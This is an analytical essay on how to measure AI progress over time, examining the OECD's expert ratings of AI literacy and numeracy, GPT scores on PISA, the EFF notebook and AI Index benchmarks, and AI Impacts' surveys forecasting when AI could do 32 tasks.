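The ratings of the six returning experts show how much one person's reading can matter. These are their average numeracy ratings, in percent, without the Maybes.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51 | 98 | +47 |
| Jim Spohrer | 91 | 98 | +7 |
| Art Graesser | 21 | 59 | +38 |
| Ernest Davis | 19 | 48 | +29 |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98 | 95 | −3 |
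| Vasile Rus | 70 | 2 | −68 |
| Mean of all six | 58 | 67 | +8 |
| Mean without Rus | 56 | 80 | +24 |

Four of the six experts raised their ratings, and Hobbs's hardly changed. Rus's fell from 70 percent to almost zero. He told the OECD that he had assumed a more general system than he had in 2016, so his drop is not evidence about the technology. Without him, the average gain rises from 8 points to 24.

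Still, 24 points should not be taken as the true figure, because other raters may have changed their reading as Rus did, but without mentioning it. If Forbus moved from a general system towards narrow programs, part of his 47-point gain is as spurious as Rus's loss. Removing a rater with a spurious loss while keeping any with spurious gains will bias the result upwards.

The majority rule limits Rus's effect on this group's result, because Rus has only one vote in six. By majority vote, the returning experts thought AI could solve 54 percent of the Level 3 questions in 2016 and 93 percent in 2021. The full panels' figure fell by 19 points over the same period.

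Changes in membership account for at least part of this gap. All five people who left after 2016 had rated AI's numeracy higher than Forbus had, and two of them higher than Hobbs. Among the five newcomers, Graham and Cohn gave the highest numeracy ratings of 2021, but Witbrock, Bhagavatula and Hernández-Orallo were among the most negative. The repeat therefore replaced five fairly optimistic raters with five people, most of whom rated AI very low. The OECD could not have known this when it invited them, but it could have reduced the effect by bringing back more of the first panel, or by asking every newcomer to also rate AI as of 2016, although hindsight would have biased those answers.

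It is hard to tell from this evidence how much AI's numeracy changed between 2016 and 2021. The OECD concludes from the discussions that it probably changed little, because researchers and companies had taken little interest in problems of this kind. Four of the six people who gave ratings in both years thought otherwise. Neither view has a firm basis, because the 2016 ratings were largely guesses.

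### A second attempt with specialists

The OECD tried to fix the question before putting it to the four specialists, Pradeep Dasigi, Daniel Hendrycks, Aviv Keren and Rik Koncel-Kedziorski. It gave each of them a description of the skills PIAAC is meant to measure and nine sample questions, and required them to outline a single system for the whole test before rating it. It also let them assume a larger budget and ignore trivial obstacles in a task's format, such as having to click on an answer.

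The four experts found the task clear, and the variety of questions no longer caused a dispute. But one still gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones, and two were in between. The standard deviation of their average ratings was 24 points, down from 35 among the 11 raters of 2021 but well above the 14.5 to 17.3 points of the literacy and science ratings.

This time the specialists disagreed about how to apply the rule that allowed a year for preparation. Google's Minerva and other language models adapted to mathematics had come out between the two rounds. Three of the specialists reasoned that, at this pace, a team would very likely succeed within the year. The fourth rated only the techniques that existed at the time and gave low marks, but he too expected AI to pass the test within about a year. The OECD concluded that future instructions should set a shorter preparation period.

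This problem would affect any repeat that keeps the 2016 wording. "A year of preparation with current techniques" is fairly clear when techniques change slowly. When they change every few months, experts have to decide whether the imaginary team may use techniques released during that year. The same wording then allows for more AI progress than it did before.

The numeracy score for 2021 therefore combines two dates, two budgets and two sets of instructions. The OECD pooled all 15 ratings because the two groups' results were similar. Pooling is defensible for a snapshot but a poor choice for a repeat of the 2016 study, because the ratings of the 11 alone would have kept more of the original conditions.

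### From rating to testing

The OECD next tried a larger panel in 2022, when it asked experts to rate AI on 20 published science questions from PISA, its test of fifteen-year-olds. Twelve people from the earlier rounds discussed their results as before. The OECD also invited more than 180 new experts to an online survey without discussion, and 33 took part. On easy questions, the average confidence that AI could succeed was 78 percent in the small group and 73 percent in the large one. On hard questions, it was 56 and 45 percent. The survey was quicker and cheaper, and it represented a wider range of opinion. However, averaging over many people reduces random error but does not correct a misreading that most of them share.

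By the time the OECD published its PIAAC results in 2023, asking experts was no longer the only way to assess AI capability. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone could give a language model a test question and look at the answer. This removes much of the generality problem, because testers can check whether a particular system, such as GPT-4, solves the question about travel expenses without having to imagine a team, a budget or a year of work.

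The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* compares OpenAI's GPT models with students in the three main PISA subjects. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 solved 35 percent of a set of tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40 percent in March 2023, while students averaged 51 percent. The models did better than the average student in reading and science. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 73 percent of the reading questions and 66 percent of the science questions, and GPT-4 solved 85 percent and 84 percent.

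*ChatGPT and PISA*, a post by Andreas Schleicher on the OECD's education blog, reports different figures, with mathematics rising from 28 to 46 percent and science from 65 to 85. Its science figures nearly match those in *Putting AI to the test*, but its gain in mathematics is 18 points instead of 5. The two publications may draw on different tasks or scoring methods. The figures in *Putting AI to the test* are safer to use because it is the OECD's dedicated publication on the comparison and also gives the students' score on the tasks.

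The dates also disagree. Schleicher places ChatGPT's first result in March 2022, eight months before its release, so the date is probably a mistake. The OECD dates the scores to November 2022 and March 2023, but its education page gives those months as the models' release dates, so they may not be when the tests were run. If the models are four months apart, the gain in mathematics is 1.25 points a month by the OECD's figures and 4.5 by Schleicher's. Extending these two rates would give very different dates for AI overtaking the students.

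Direct testing thus needs careful records as much as expert judgement does. To repeat these runs, an assessor would have to know the exact questions, the version of each model and the test setup, including how the OECD handled pictures. If the questions were public, as the 20 science questions in the rating study were, they may also have been in the models' training data.

In science, the experts' average confidence in AI was 61 percent, and GPT-3.5 solved 66 percent of the questions. The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of the experts' judgement than it appears, because an average confidence of 61 percent is not a prediction that AI will solve 61 percent of the questions. The experts were also rating what a well-funded team could build, not a model that the public could already use. Comparing the ratings and results question by question would be a better check. If GPT-3.5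 had failed mainly on the questions that experts rated low, that would be stronger evidence of good judgement than the similar averages are.

The PISA results cannot extend the PIAAC series either. GPT-4's 85 percent in reading is its score on PISA questions, while the panel's 80 percent in literacy is the share of PIAAC questions that a majority of experts thought AI could answer. To link them, someone would have to give the same model both tests. The OECD instead decided to combine expert judgement with direct tests in a new set of ability scales.

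### The forecast for 2026

The 2021 panel's 11 members also predicted, by majority, that AI would be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question in 2026, which should now be easy to check. The four specialists, who gave a single rating for the whole numeracy test, came to the same conclusion about numeracy. In 2016, three forecasters had expected AI to solve only 40 percent of the hardest numeracy questions in 2026. The OECD had shortened the forecast horizon from ten years to five because researchers regularly plan three to five years ahead when they apply for grants.

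No published test seems to have settled the forecast. The OECD tested GPT models on PISA, and GPT-4 was still far from a perfect score in mathematics in 2023. AI has improved so much since then that a leading model of late 2026 is unlikely to fail a question about travel expenses. The panel was probably right about the great majority of the questions, but it may have been wrong about some that depend on details in a picture, like the packaged bottles that the experts considered very difficult for AI.

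It also depends on what counts as solving the test. The forecast of 100 percent means that, for each question, most experts with a firm opinion expected AI to succeed. They did not necessarily expect one system to answer all 113 questions correctly in a single sitting. A model with a 98 percent chance on each question, independently of the others, would answer every question correctly only about one time in ten. It would still do better than adults at Level 4, who answer 86 percent of the literacy questions and 90 percent of the numeracy questions correctly.

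A fair test would use the original questions and one system for each skill, as the 2021 instructions required, and report the score at each difficulty level. The OECD could run it for very little money. It would have to choose the pass mark before looking at the results, since the panel never named one.

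## Published results collected in 2017: the EFF notebook and the AI Index

The OECD relied on expert opinion because nobody had run AI systems on its adult skills test. For many narrower tasks, researchers had already published scores, and in 2017 two projects began to collect them: an online notebook by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. EFF stopped updating its notebook after 2017. The AI Index still comes out every year, but its editors have dropped or replaced most of the first edition's performance measures.

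### Problems, metrics and measurements

When EFF launched the project, it said there was no good single place to look up the best results in machine learning. It wanted to separate hype from real progress and find out which kinds of AI it would soon have to deal with as legal, political or safety issues. Two of its staff built the notebook, a web page that combines text, data and the code that draws its graphs. Anyone could propose additions.

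Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, organised the data in three layers. A problem is a category of task, such as recognising what a picture shows. A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a public dataset. A measurement is one system's score on a metric at a certain time. They wanted metrics to specify the training data as well as the task, because a system can solve a task with one amount of data but fail with less. Their example is bAbI, a set of simple reading questions from Facebook. Systems had solved it with 10,000 training examples for each type of question, but not with 1,000.

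Some problems also have a label that compares them with human ability. "Agi" means that most capable humans can do the task, "super" that only the best humans or human organisations can, and "verysuper" that neither humans nor human organisations can. Eckersley and Nasser applied the labels by judgement and called human performance a very arbitrary standard. They counted some problems in understanding scientific papers as superhuman because so few people can read such papers. They withheld the "agi" label from avoiding reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, because addiction shows that people are only partly resistant to it. Since the labels describe human ability, they don't go out of date when AI improves, but they also don't show how close AI was to that ability in 2017.

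Much of the data came from earlier collections, including Katja Grace's study of progress in six kinds of algorithm and the Swedish Computer Chess Association's records of chess programs. Eckersley and Nasser filled gaps from research papers. The notebook's instructions asked contributors to date each result by the first version of the paper that reported it, but Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not carefully checked the dates of roughly the first 100 measurements. Errors of a few months could distort an estimate of how fast AI was improving in 2016 and 2017, though they hardly matter for a trend over nine years.

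### How good the evidence was

EFF copied the scores that research teams reported in their papers, so it had no control over the test setups. The notebook sometimes marks where these setups differed. Some Atari scores come from games that began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, and others from games that began at a position sampled from expert human play.

The instructions also prioritized results at or near the best of their day. This makes sense for tracking the limits of the technology, but it leaves out most failures, and the records usually belong to different systems. The best chess program of 2017, for example, could not describe a photograph. Eckersley and Nasser were aware of this and listed, as an unsolved metric, a single system that could solve all the other solved problems in the notebook. Comparing their records with the scores of one general model from 2026 therefore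 understates the change, because it sets many specialists against one generalist.

The notebook's human reference scores vary in quality. For predicting text, it cites Claude Shannon's 1951 experiment, which put human performance at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, where a lower number means better prediction. A program that needs 1.0 bits is better than people if compared with the upper figure, but much worse if compared with the lower one. Later studies gave about 1.3 bits, and much higher figures for some texts. For telling instrumental music from songs, the notebook gives a human score of 99 percent "because there are known examples of possible confusion", which looks more like an assumption than a measurement.

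A collection of published results can only cover what researchers have found a way to test. The EFF notebook partly makes up for this by also listing problems that have no metric, such as learning about a catastrophic mistake without ever making it, but entries without results can't serve as baselines. Its contents list has sections on games, vision, language and music, but none on robotics. In 2026 the AI Index reported that robots succeed at 12 percent of real household tasks, and the notebook has no earlier figure to compare with this.

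### Contests with new questions

The notebook includes results from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges try to tell chatbots from people. From 2014 the organisers also gave the programs standard questions and rated each answer as plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. Eckersley and Nasser warned that this metric "is not stable" because the questions have to change every year. They suggested also giving each year's questions to the most successful past entrants.

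The old chatbots would then serve as an anchor, and having the same judges rate old and new programs together would reduce the panel effect. Keeping working copies is easy for small programs like these but harder for a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

The problem still exists. To reduce the risk of contamination, the MathArena benchmark tests models on mathematics contests soon after the problems are released. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts accuracy on it at about 83 percent in November 2025 and 97 percent in December. The rise could come from better models, easier problems or both. Testing November's models on December's problems would show how much came from each.

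### School science exams

The notebook gives exact scores for Aristo, a system that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) built to answer school science questions. The scores come from the institute's staff and cover a public collection of 5,059 real exam questions. If every question has four options, guessing earns 25 percent, so the last column corrects for guessing by subtracting 25 from the score and dividing by 75.

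| Multiple-choice questions | Aristo in 2017, test set | Allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary, without diagrams | 61.3% | 48% |
| Elementary, with diagrams | 36.3% | 15% |
| Middle school, without diagrams | 57.9% | 44% |
| Middle school, with diagrams | 34.3% | 12% |

Text search may account for much of the scores of around 60 percent, which look like moderate ability in science. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, ran two simple programs on 7,787 school science questions without diagrams. One searched a large body of web text for the question together with each possible answer. The other chose the answer whose words most often appear near the question's words. Both could answer that a barometer measures air pressure, because many web pages mention the two together.

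The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which is unrelated to the later ARC-AGI puzzles, has a Challenge Set of the 2,590 questions that both a search program and a word-association program got wrong, and an Easy Set of the rest. When the test scores for the two sets are weighted by size, the search program gets 50 percent overall and the word-association program 53. Aristo's 2017 scores on similar questions were not much higher.

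More advanced systems mostly scored between 50 and 63 percent on the Easy Set, but none did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set, where the best got 27 percent. This is partly because the Challenge Set was made up of questions that a search program had answered incorrectly, and most of the advanced systems also began with a search. The results still show why a single average is a risky baseline, since the average on a mixed test can rise for years as systems improve on the easy questions but not on the hard ones.

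*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo had scored 91.6 percent on New York's eighth-grade science exam, again on multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3 percent on an eighth-grade science test. Aristo now combined eight methods, but most of its success came from the large language models BERT and RoBERTa.

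Three checks by the team make it unlikely that Aristo had merely learned the quirks of one set of exams. Aristo averaged 93.3 percent on eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which had not been available when the project began. A version given only the possible answers, without the question, scored 38 percent across all the test sets, so the answers alone revealed little about which one was correct. When the researchers added wrong answers chosen to fool the system, its scores fell by about 10 percent.

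The 2019 result is 34 points higher than the notebook's middle-school score, with errors falling from 42 per hundred questions to 8. But the notebook's questions came from several states, and New York's seem to have been easier for machines. In ARC, 80 percent of the New York questions fell into the Easy Set, compared with 67 percent of the whole collection. The New York test set also had only 119 questions, so chance could move the score by about five points either way. These differences are much too small to explain the improvement, but they make its exact size uncertain.

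Multiple-choice questions without diagrams also make up only about a quarter of New York's eighth-grade exam. The researchers left out questions with diagrams, so Aristo's 2019 results don't update the notebook's scores of 36 and 34 percent on those questions. Those scores are now the most useful part of the science baseline because they were barely above guessing and leave a lot of room for improvement. Modern models that accept images could be tested on the same questions.

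The questions without diagrams are now of little use for measuring leading models, because scores were close to saturation by 2019 and the questions have been free to download for years, so models may have been trained on them. Developers of smaller models still use the harder part of ARC. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes it in English and in machine-translated Italian. The AI Index now tracks PhD-level science questions instead, and leading models have reached the human reference score on those too.

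### Writing programs

The notebook describes the problem of writing programs from ordinary-language descriptions as "very unsolved". Its main metric was card2code, a DeepMind dataset based on the card games Magic: The Gathering and Hearthstone. A system reads a card and must write the code that makes it work in a computer version of the game. Eckersley and Nasser thought the task might be slightly harder than technical problems with precise requirements, such as designing a circuit, because ordinary-language descriptions often leave details open.

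The 2026 AI Index covers much larger tasks than card2code, which it doesn't report. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair a fault in a real software project, given the code and a description of the fault. By February 2026 the best model solved 76.8 percent of these tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where systems do jobs such as setting up a server, the best score rose from 20 percent in February 2025 to 77.3 percent a year later. On Vibe Code Bench, which asks for a complete web application, the best model solved about 57 percent of the tasks. "Very unsolved" was clearly no longer true, even before stronger models came out later in 2026.

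Progress since 2017 is harder to express as a number. The phrase "very unsolved" lets a reader tell that systems have improved but not by how much, and card2code scores can't be compared directly with SWE-bench scores. Testing a current model on the original cards would risk contamination, because the cards and their code have been online since at least 2017. An assessor who used new cards would also have to test a 2017 system on them, as in the remedy proposed for the Loebner Prize.

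### The AI Index after nine editions

The first AI Index had a broader purpose than the notebook. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separated measures of activity, such as conference attendance and investment, from technical performance. The performance section followed eight tasks: recognising objects in pictures, answering questions about pictures, parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), translation, finding answers in a text, recognising speech, proving theorems and solving logic puzzles (SAT problems). The report also compared AI with people and discussed why such comparisons are difficult.

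Tech Monitor took several figures from its charts. Object recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, was near 98 percent accuracy and had been better than human since 2015. On SQuAD, which asks for the passage in a text that answers a question, systems approached 80 percent in November 2017, compared with 82 percent for people. Parsing had risen from 93 percent in 2012, measured only on sentences of fewer than 40 words, to almost 95 percent on sentences of any length. If long sentences are harder to parse, the two-point rise understates the improvement.

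The editors at first meant to keep the same measures, but by 2026 few of the original ones remained. The AI Index (2018) updated the previous year's figures and described continuous tracking as critical to its mission. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) then introduced newer language tests. The AI Index (2021) measured speech recognition on a dataset called LibriSpeech and counted the translation systems on sale, which does not measure how well any of them translates.

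| Measure in 2017 | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Object recognition (ImageNet) | Still in the main chart |
| Questions about pictures (VQA) | Still in the main chart |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD) | SQuAD 2.0, a harder version |
| Proving theorems | Covered through other tests, including Olympiad problems |
| Parsing, translation, speech recognition, SAT problems | No section of their own |

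The ImageNet comparison is the longest but the least informative, because scores were already close to saturation in 2017. The second version of SQuAD added questions that the text does not answer, so a system also has to recognise when to give no answer. Comparing scores directly across the two versions would therefore mix progress with added difficulty. The 2026 edition has no nine-year comparison for speech or translation, although both technologies are in wide use.

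The main chart also uses a different scale, showing each year's best score as a percentage of the human score on the same test. A system that gets 80 percent where people get 82 appears at 98 percent of the human level. A perfect score appears at 122 percent if people score 82, but at only 105 percent if they score 95. One line may therefore end higher than another only because people did worse on that test.

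The scale can also confuse readers within one edition. The 2026 report puts performance on SWE-bench Verified "close to 100%" in 2025, but a later page lists the best model's score as 76.8 percent in February 2026. The most likely explanation is that the first figure is relative to human performance and the second is the share of tasks solved. A reader who compared the two figures directly would conclude that AI had become worse at programming.

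Editors tend to add a benchmark while systems still do badly on it, and once systems do well, it can measure little further progress. The chart therefore fills up with steep lines. Each rise may be real, but the steepness partly reflects when the editors chose the tests, so it is not a measure of how fast AI in general is improving. Statistical indices that combine benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, are designed to address this by linking old and new tests.

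The quality of the evidence has not improved as much as the technology. Stanford HAI assumes that the results companies report are accurate, although its 2026 report notes cases in which independent testers got lower scores than the developers. The report also gives error rates of up to 42 percent for widely used benchmarks. That figure may overstate the problem, because the chart behind it measures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. The share among all questions could be much lower.

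### What happened to the records

EFF had hoped that a coalition of organisations would take over the notebook, but the page now carries a notice that the project was active during 2017 and has not been updated since. The text is still online, and copies of the code remain on the code-sharing site GitHub. EFF also provided the measurements as a single data file, which others could use without the notebook's software.

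Papers with Code later served much the same purpose on a larger scale. It linked papers to their code and ranked results by task, dataset and metric, a structure close to the notebook's. According to Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched the site in 2018, and Facebook, later renamed Meta, bought it in December 2019 and closed it on July 24, 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that the rankings are gone and that the address now leads to a list of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

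The site has closed, but its data is still available. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) points to files on GitHub with the last public copy of the site's papers, methods, datasets and results. Nobody updates these files any more, but researchers can still use them to look up the best published scores from before July 2025. Codesota runs a competing service and has an interest in presenting the old one as finished, but it gives the same closure date as Coursera.

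Other collections partly replace some of the AI Index's lost measures. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) includes ImageNet, both versions of SQuAD, and Switchboard, a speech recognition test based on telephone conversations. Its data end in 2023, and its scores are rescaled so that the first result on each test is −100 and human performance is zero. Anyone who wants the original percentages has to go back to the source.

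In May 2026 Niels, a Hugging Face employee, launched a successor to Papers with Code at a new address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported about 3,000 results after the first week. AI agents extract the scores from papers, and Niels wrote on Hacker News that he was the only person checking them. He had so far covered only high-impact papers that he knew contained leading results. Automation can collect far more results than EFF's small team could, but a wrong score or date can also spread quickly if one person has to check everything.

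## Expert surveys that list what AI cannot yet do

A survey of experts can cover tasks that no machine has done, unlike the results collected in the EFF notebook and the AI Index. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and four colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Their questions also serve as a dated list of tasks that AI apparently could not yet do, which anyone can check later.

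### Thirty-two tasks and their dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 percent) replied. The survey asked a random subset of 24 to 52 people about each task.

Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible". The 2016 paper does not include a definition, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the one they used in two repeats of the survey. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than a year", whether or not it would choose to. Most of the questions were identical in all three surveys, so the 2016 respondents probably read the same definition. The OECD's experts also imagined a year of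 work, but with a budget of $1 million, whereas this definition limits spending only to what the richest labs can afford.

| Task, as described in 2016 | Median wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players on new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years | 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
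| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games | 8.8 | 2025 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 33.8 | 2050 |
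| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 43.4 | 2059 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent, so these dates are not simply the middle answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices. The result can also be sensitive to a few people. Suppose six of 11 respondents are certain that a task is five years away and the other five are certain that it is fifty years away. The average passes 50 percent after five years, but if one of the six switches to fifty years, it passes 50 percent only after fifty. Real respondents are less certain, so the jumps are smaller, but with only 24 to 52 answers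 per task, a gap of a year or two between two dates means little.

### What changed in the repeats

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. They kept all 32 tasks, including any they might have considered done. This is good practice for a baseline, because otherwise someone would have had to decide which tasks were finished.

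The researchers updated a few outdated background notes. In 2016 the Atari question referred to games that "have posed problems" for a well-known learning method, and in the repeats this became "initially posed problems". The task is the same, but respondents could infer from the new wording that one obstacle may be gone. To stay consistent with the earlier survey, they also kept a mistake in one version of the question about human-level AI, which asked for the probability after 40 years where the other questions said 50.

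The 2023 survey added seven tasks:

- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house
- fine-tuning an open-source language model
- finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software
- replicating a machine learning study
- conducting a machine learning study and writing it up for a leading conference
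- building a website that handles payments

The seven added descriptions are easier to check than most of the 2016 ones because they all rule out further human input. Most of the 2016 descriptions leave that open, so two careful judges could disagree about whether a result that AI reached with human help counts.

From 2022 to 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11. On average, they moved one year earlier. The researchers also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2061 in the first survey, by 2060 in the second and by 2047 in the third.

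Grace and colleagues found, however, that 15 of 18 task forecasts had moved later since 2016. The 2016 survey had 32 tasks, but the original paper's chart showed 18, so they probably compared only those. Four forecasts had to move later whatever the respondents thought of AI, because the dates forecast in 2016 for Angry Birds, poker, laundry and the computer game StarCraft had already passed by October 2023. The other delays may have occurred because researchers had been too optimistic in 2016 about some tasks, or because they read the descriptions more strictly in 2023.

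The writer Benjamin Todd describes a further round from December 2024 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). More than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median estimate of when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

### Which tasks AI has done by late 2026

The respondents predicted that 20 of the 32 tasks would be feasible by the middle of 2026. These predictions are hard to check because the researchers did not name a judge or set a pass mark. The OECD panel's forecasts for 2026 have the same problem.

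Simple Python code is the clearest success. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, and sorting a list is trivial by comparison. The description says that the system gets only a specification and some examples of lists being sorted, whereas language models have also seen quicksort many times in their training data. This difference matters little, because a model that can do a day's work on unfamiliar software is not relying on a memorised sorting routine.

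The Putnam forecast was wrong by more than two decades. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists a score of 35 out of 42 for Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That score met the gold-medal standard, though it was not perfect and the Olympiad is a different contest from the Putnam. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. It is therefore very unlikely that AI still can't do well on the Putnam, a student contest whose problems have known solutions.

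Whether AI has met the milestone for mathematical research depends on which words a judge stresses. AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". Hundreds of solved problems are enough for "routinely". But people had already posed the long-standing open problems, so solving them doesn't show that AI can choose a theorem worth proving. A judge who cares mainly about the proofs would say that AI met the milestone 33 years early, while one who also requires AI to generate the theorems would ask for more evidence. The description refers to what top journals publish "today", meaning in 2016, so the task doesn't become harder if journals raise their standards in response to AI.

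The dispute over Atari games is about what counts as "all" of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, cites the paper on DeepMind's program Agent57, which beat the standard human scores on 57 Atari games in 2020. If those 57 games, the usual test set, count as all Atari games, this was five years ahead of the 2016 forecast. But Atari's console had hundreds of games, and a stricter reading would require the others too. The definition of "feasible" favours the looser reading, because a rich lab could probably have extended the result to the other games within a year if it had chosen to.

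In the bestseller task, "good enough to make it" seems to refer to quality, but the New York Times list ranks books by sales. A mediocre novel might reach the list because people are curious about a machine-written book, while a better one might sell badly without a famous author. Blind reading by editors would be a better test, though the researchers didn't propose one. The task description also doesn't specify how much a human editor may contribute.

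Of the forecast tasks, folding laundry is the most likely to be overdue. It was forecast for early 2022, but the 2026 AI Index put robots' success rate on real household tasks at only 12 percent. Folding may be easier than the average household task, but a video of a robot folding a shirt would not be enough to show that the forecast had been met, because the robot must fold as well and as fast as a shop employee. The researchers surveyed in 2016 therefore seem to have been too optimistic about laundry, although they were far too pessimistic about mathematics.

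Cost matters much more for some questions than for others. A proof that costs millions of dollars in computing still counts towards the theorem milestone, because the task only has to be feasible for a rich lab. It would not count towards high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. That broader milestone clearly has not been met, since robots still fail at most housework. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10 percent chance by 2025, so its absence is consistent with their forecast.

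### How the question changes the answer

Half of the respondents estimated how likely a task was to be feasible after fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 in the repeats. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both versions measure points on the same probability curve, but they produced different answers. In 2023, the 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the fixed-years version and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version.

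The researchers reply that they combine the two versions because the forecasting literature gives no clear guidance on which is more accurate. Surveys that use the same mix can then be compared, even if the combined date is wrong. The researchers also point out that even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The change between the two surveys is therefore better established than either date.

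Asking about jobs produces a larger gap. In 2016, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but a 50 percent chance of being able to do every occupation only within 122 years. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. The gap was still about 70 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, though they note that the question about jobs followed several about particular occupations. They concede that such large effects suggest that even the averaged answers are not an accurate guide. This is a strong argument for using the list of tasks as the baseline and treating the dates as a record of opinion.

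### Who answered

Only 21 percent of the people invited replied in 2016, 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to reply, the forecasts will be too early.

The researchers kept their invitations vague about the survey's content and paid respondents, offering $50 or an equivalent reward in 2023. They also used public information to compare respondents with people who had not replied. In 2016, non-respondents had an average of 4,528 citations, against 2,741 for respondents, and 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, although non-respondents had about 65 percent more citations. They also found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's forecast for high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, only 7.6 percent of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about when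 such AI would arrive, so enthusiasts and worriers did not dominate the sample. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may still have differed from non-respondents in ways they could not check.

In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. A repeat survey with more people who had studied in Asia would therefore produce earlier dates even if nobody had changed their mind. A similar panel effect distorted the OECD's numeracy ratings. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two. The researchers looked separately at people who had published at the original two conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

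### Hanson's fraction of the way

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he put the figure at 5 to 10 percent for the probability-related research he knew best, and saw no noticeable acceleration.

Over the following years he put the question to about 15 experts in fields such as analogical reasoning and natural language processing. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that most answers were below 10 percent and that only one expert had seen progress speed up. At a constant pace, a field that covers 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years would take 200 to 400 years to cover all of it.

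A fraction can show partial progress that a list of tasks misses. A robot that goes from folding no shirts to folding them at half a shop employee's speed still fails the 2016 laundry task, but a subfield expert could reflect that improvement in a percentage.

Nobody can measure the distance to human-level abilities. The question doesn't define the term, and experts may revise their idea of it as they learn how hard the problem is. If an expert answers 10 percent in one year and 8 percent ten years later, the field has not gone backwards, but readers can't tell from the two answers how much progress it made and how much the expert's estimate of the remaining work changed.

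The question covers the previous 20 years, so repeating it later also moves its starting point. Suppose that in 1992 a field was 100 steps from human level, and that it had taken 5 steps by 2002, 10 by 2012 and 25 by 2022. The correct answer in 2012 is 10 percent. The correct answer in 2022 is 21 percent, because the field took 20 of the 95 steps that remained in 2002. The field took 15 steps between the two surveys, but neither adding nor subtracting the two percentages gives 15. Fixing the start at 1992 would solve this problem, but the finish would still be undefined.

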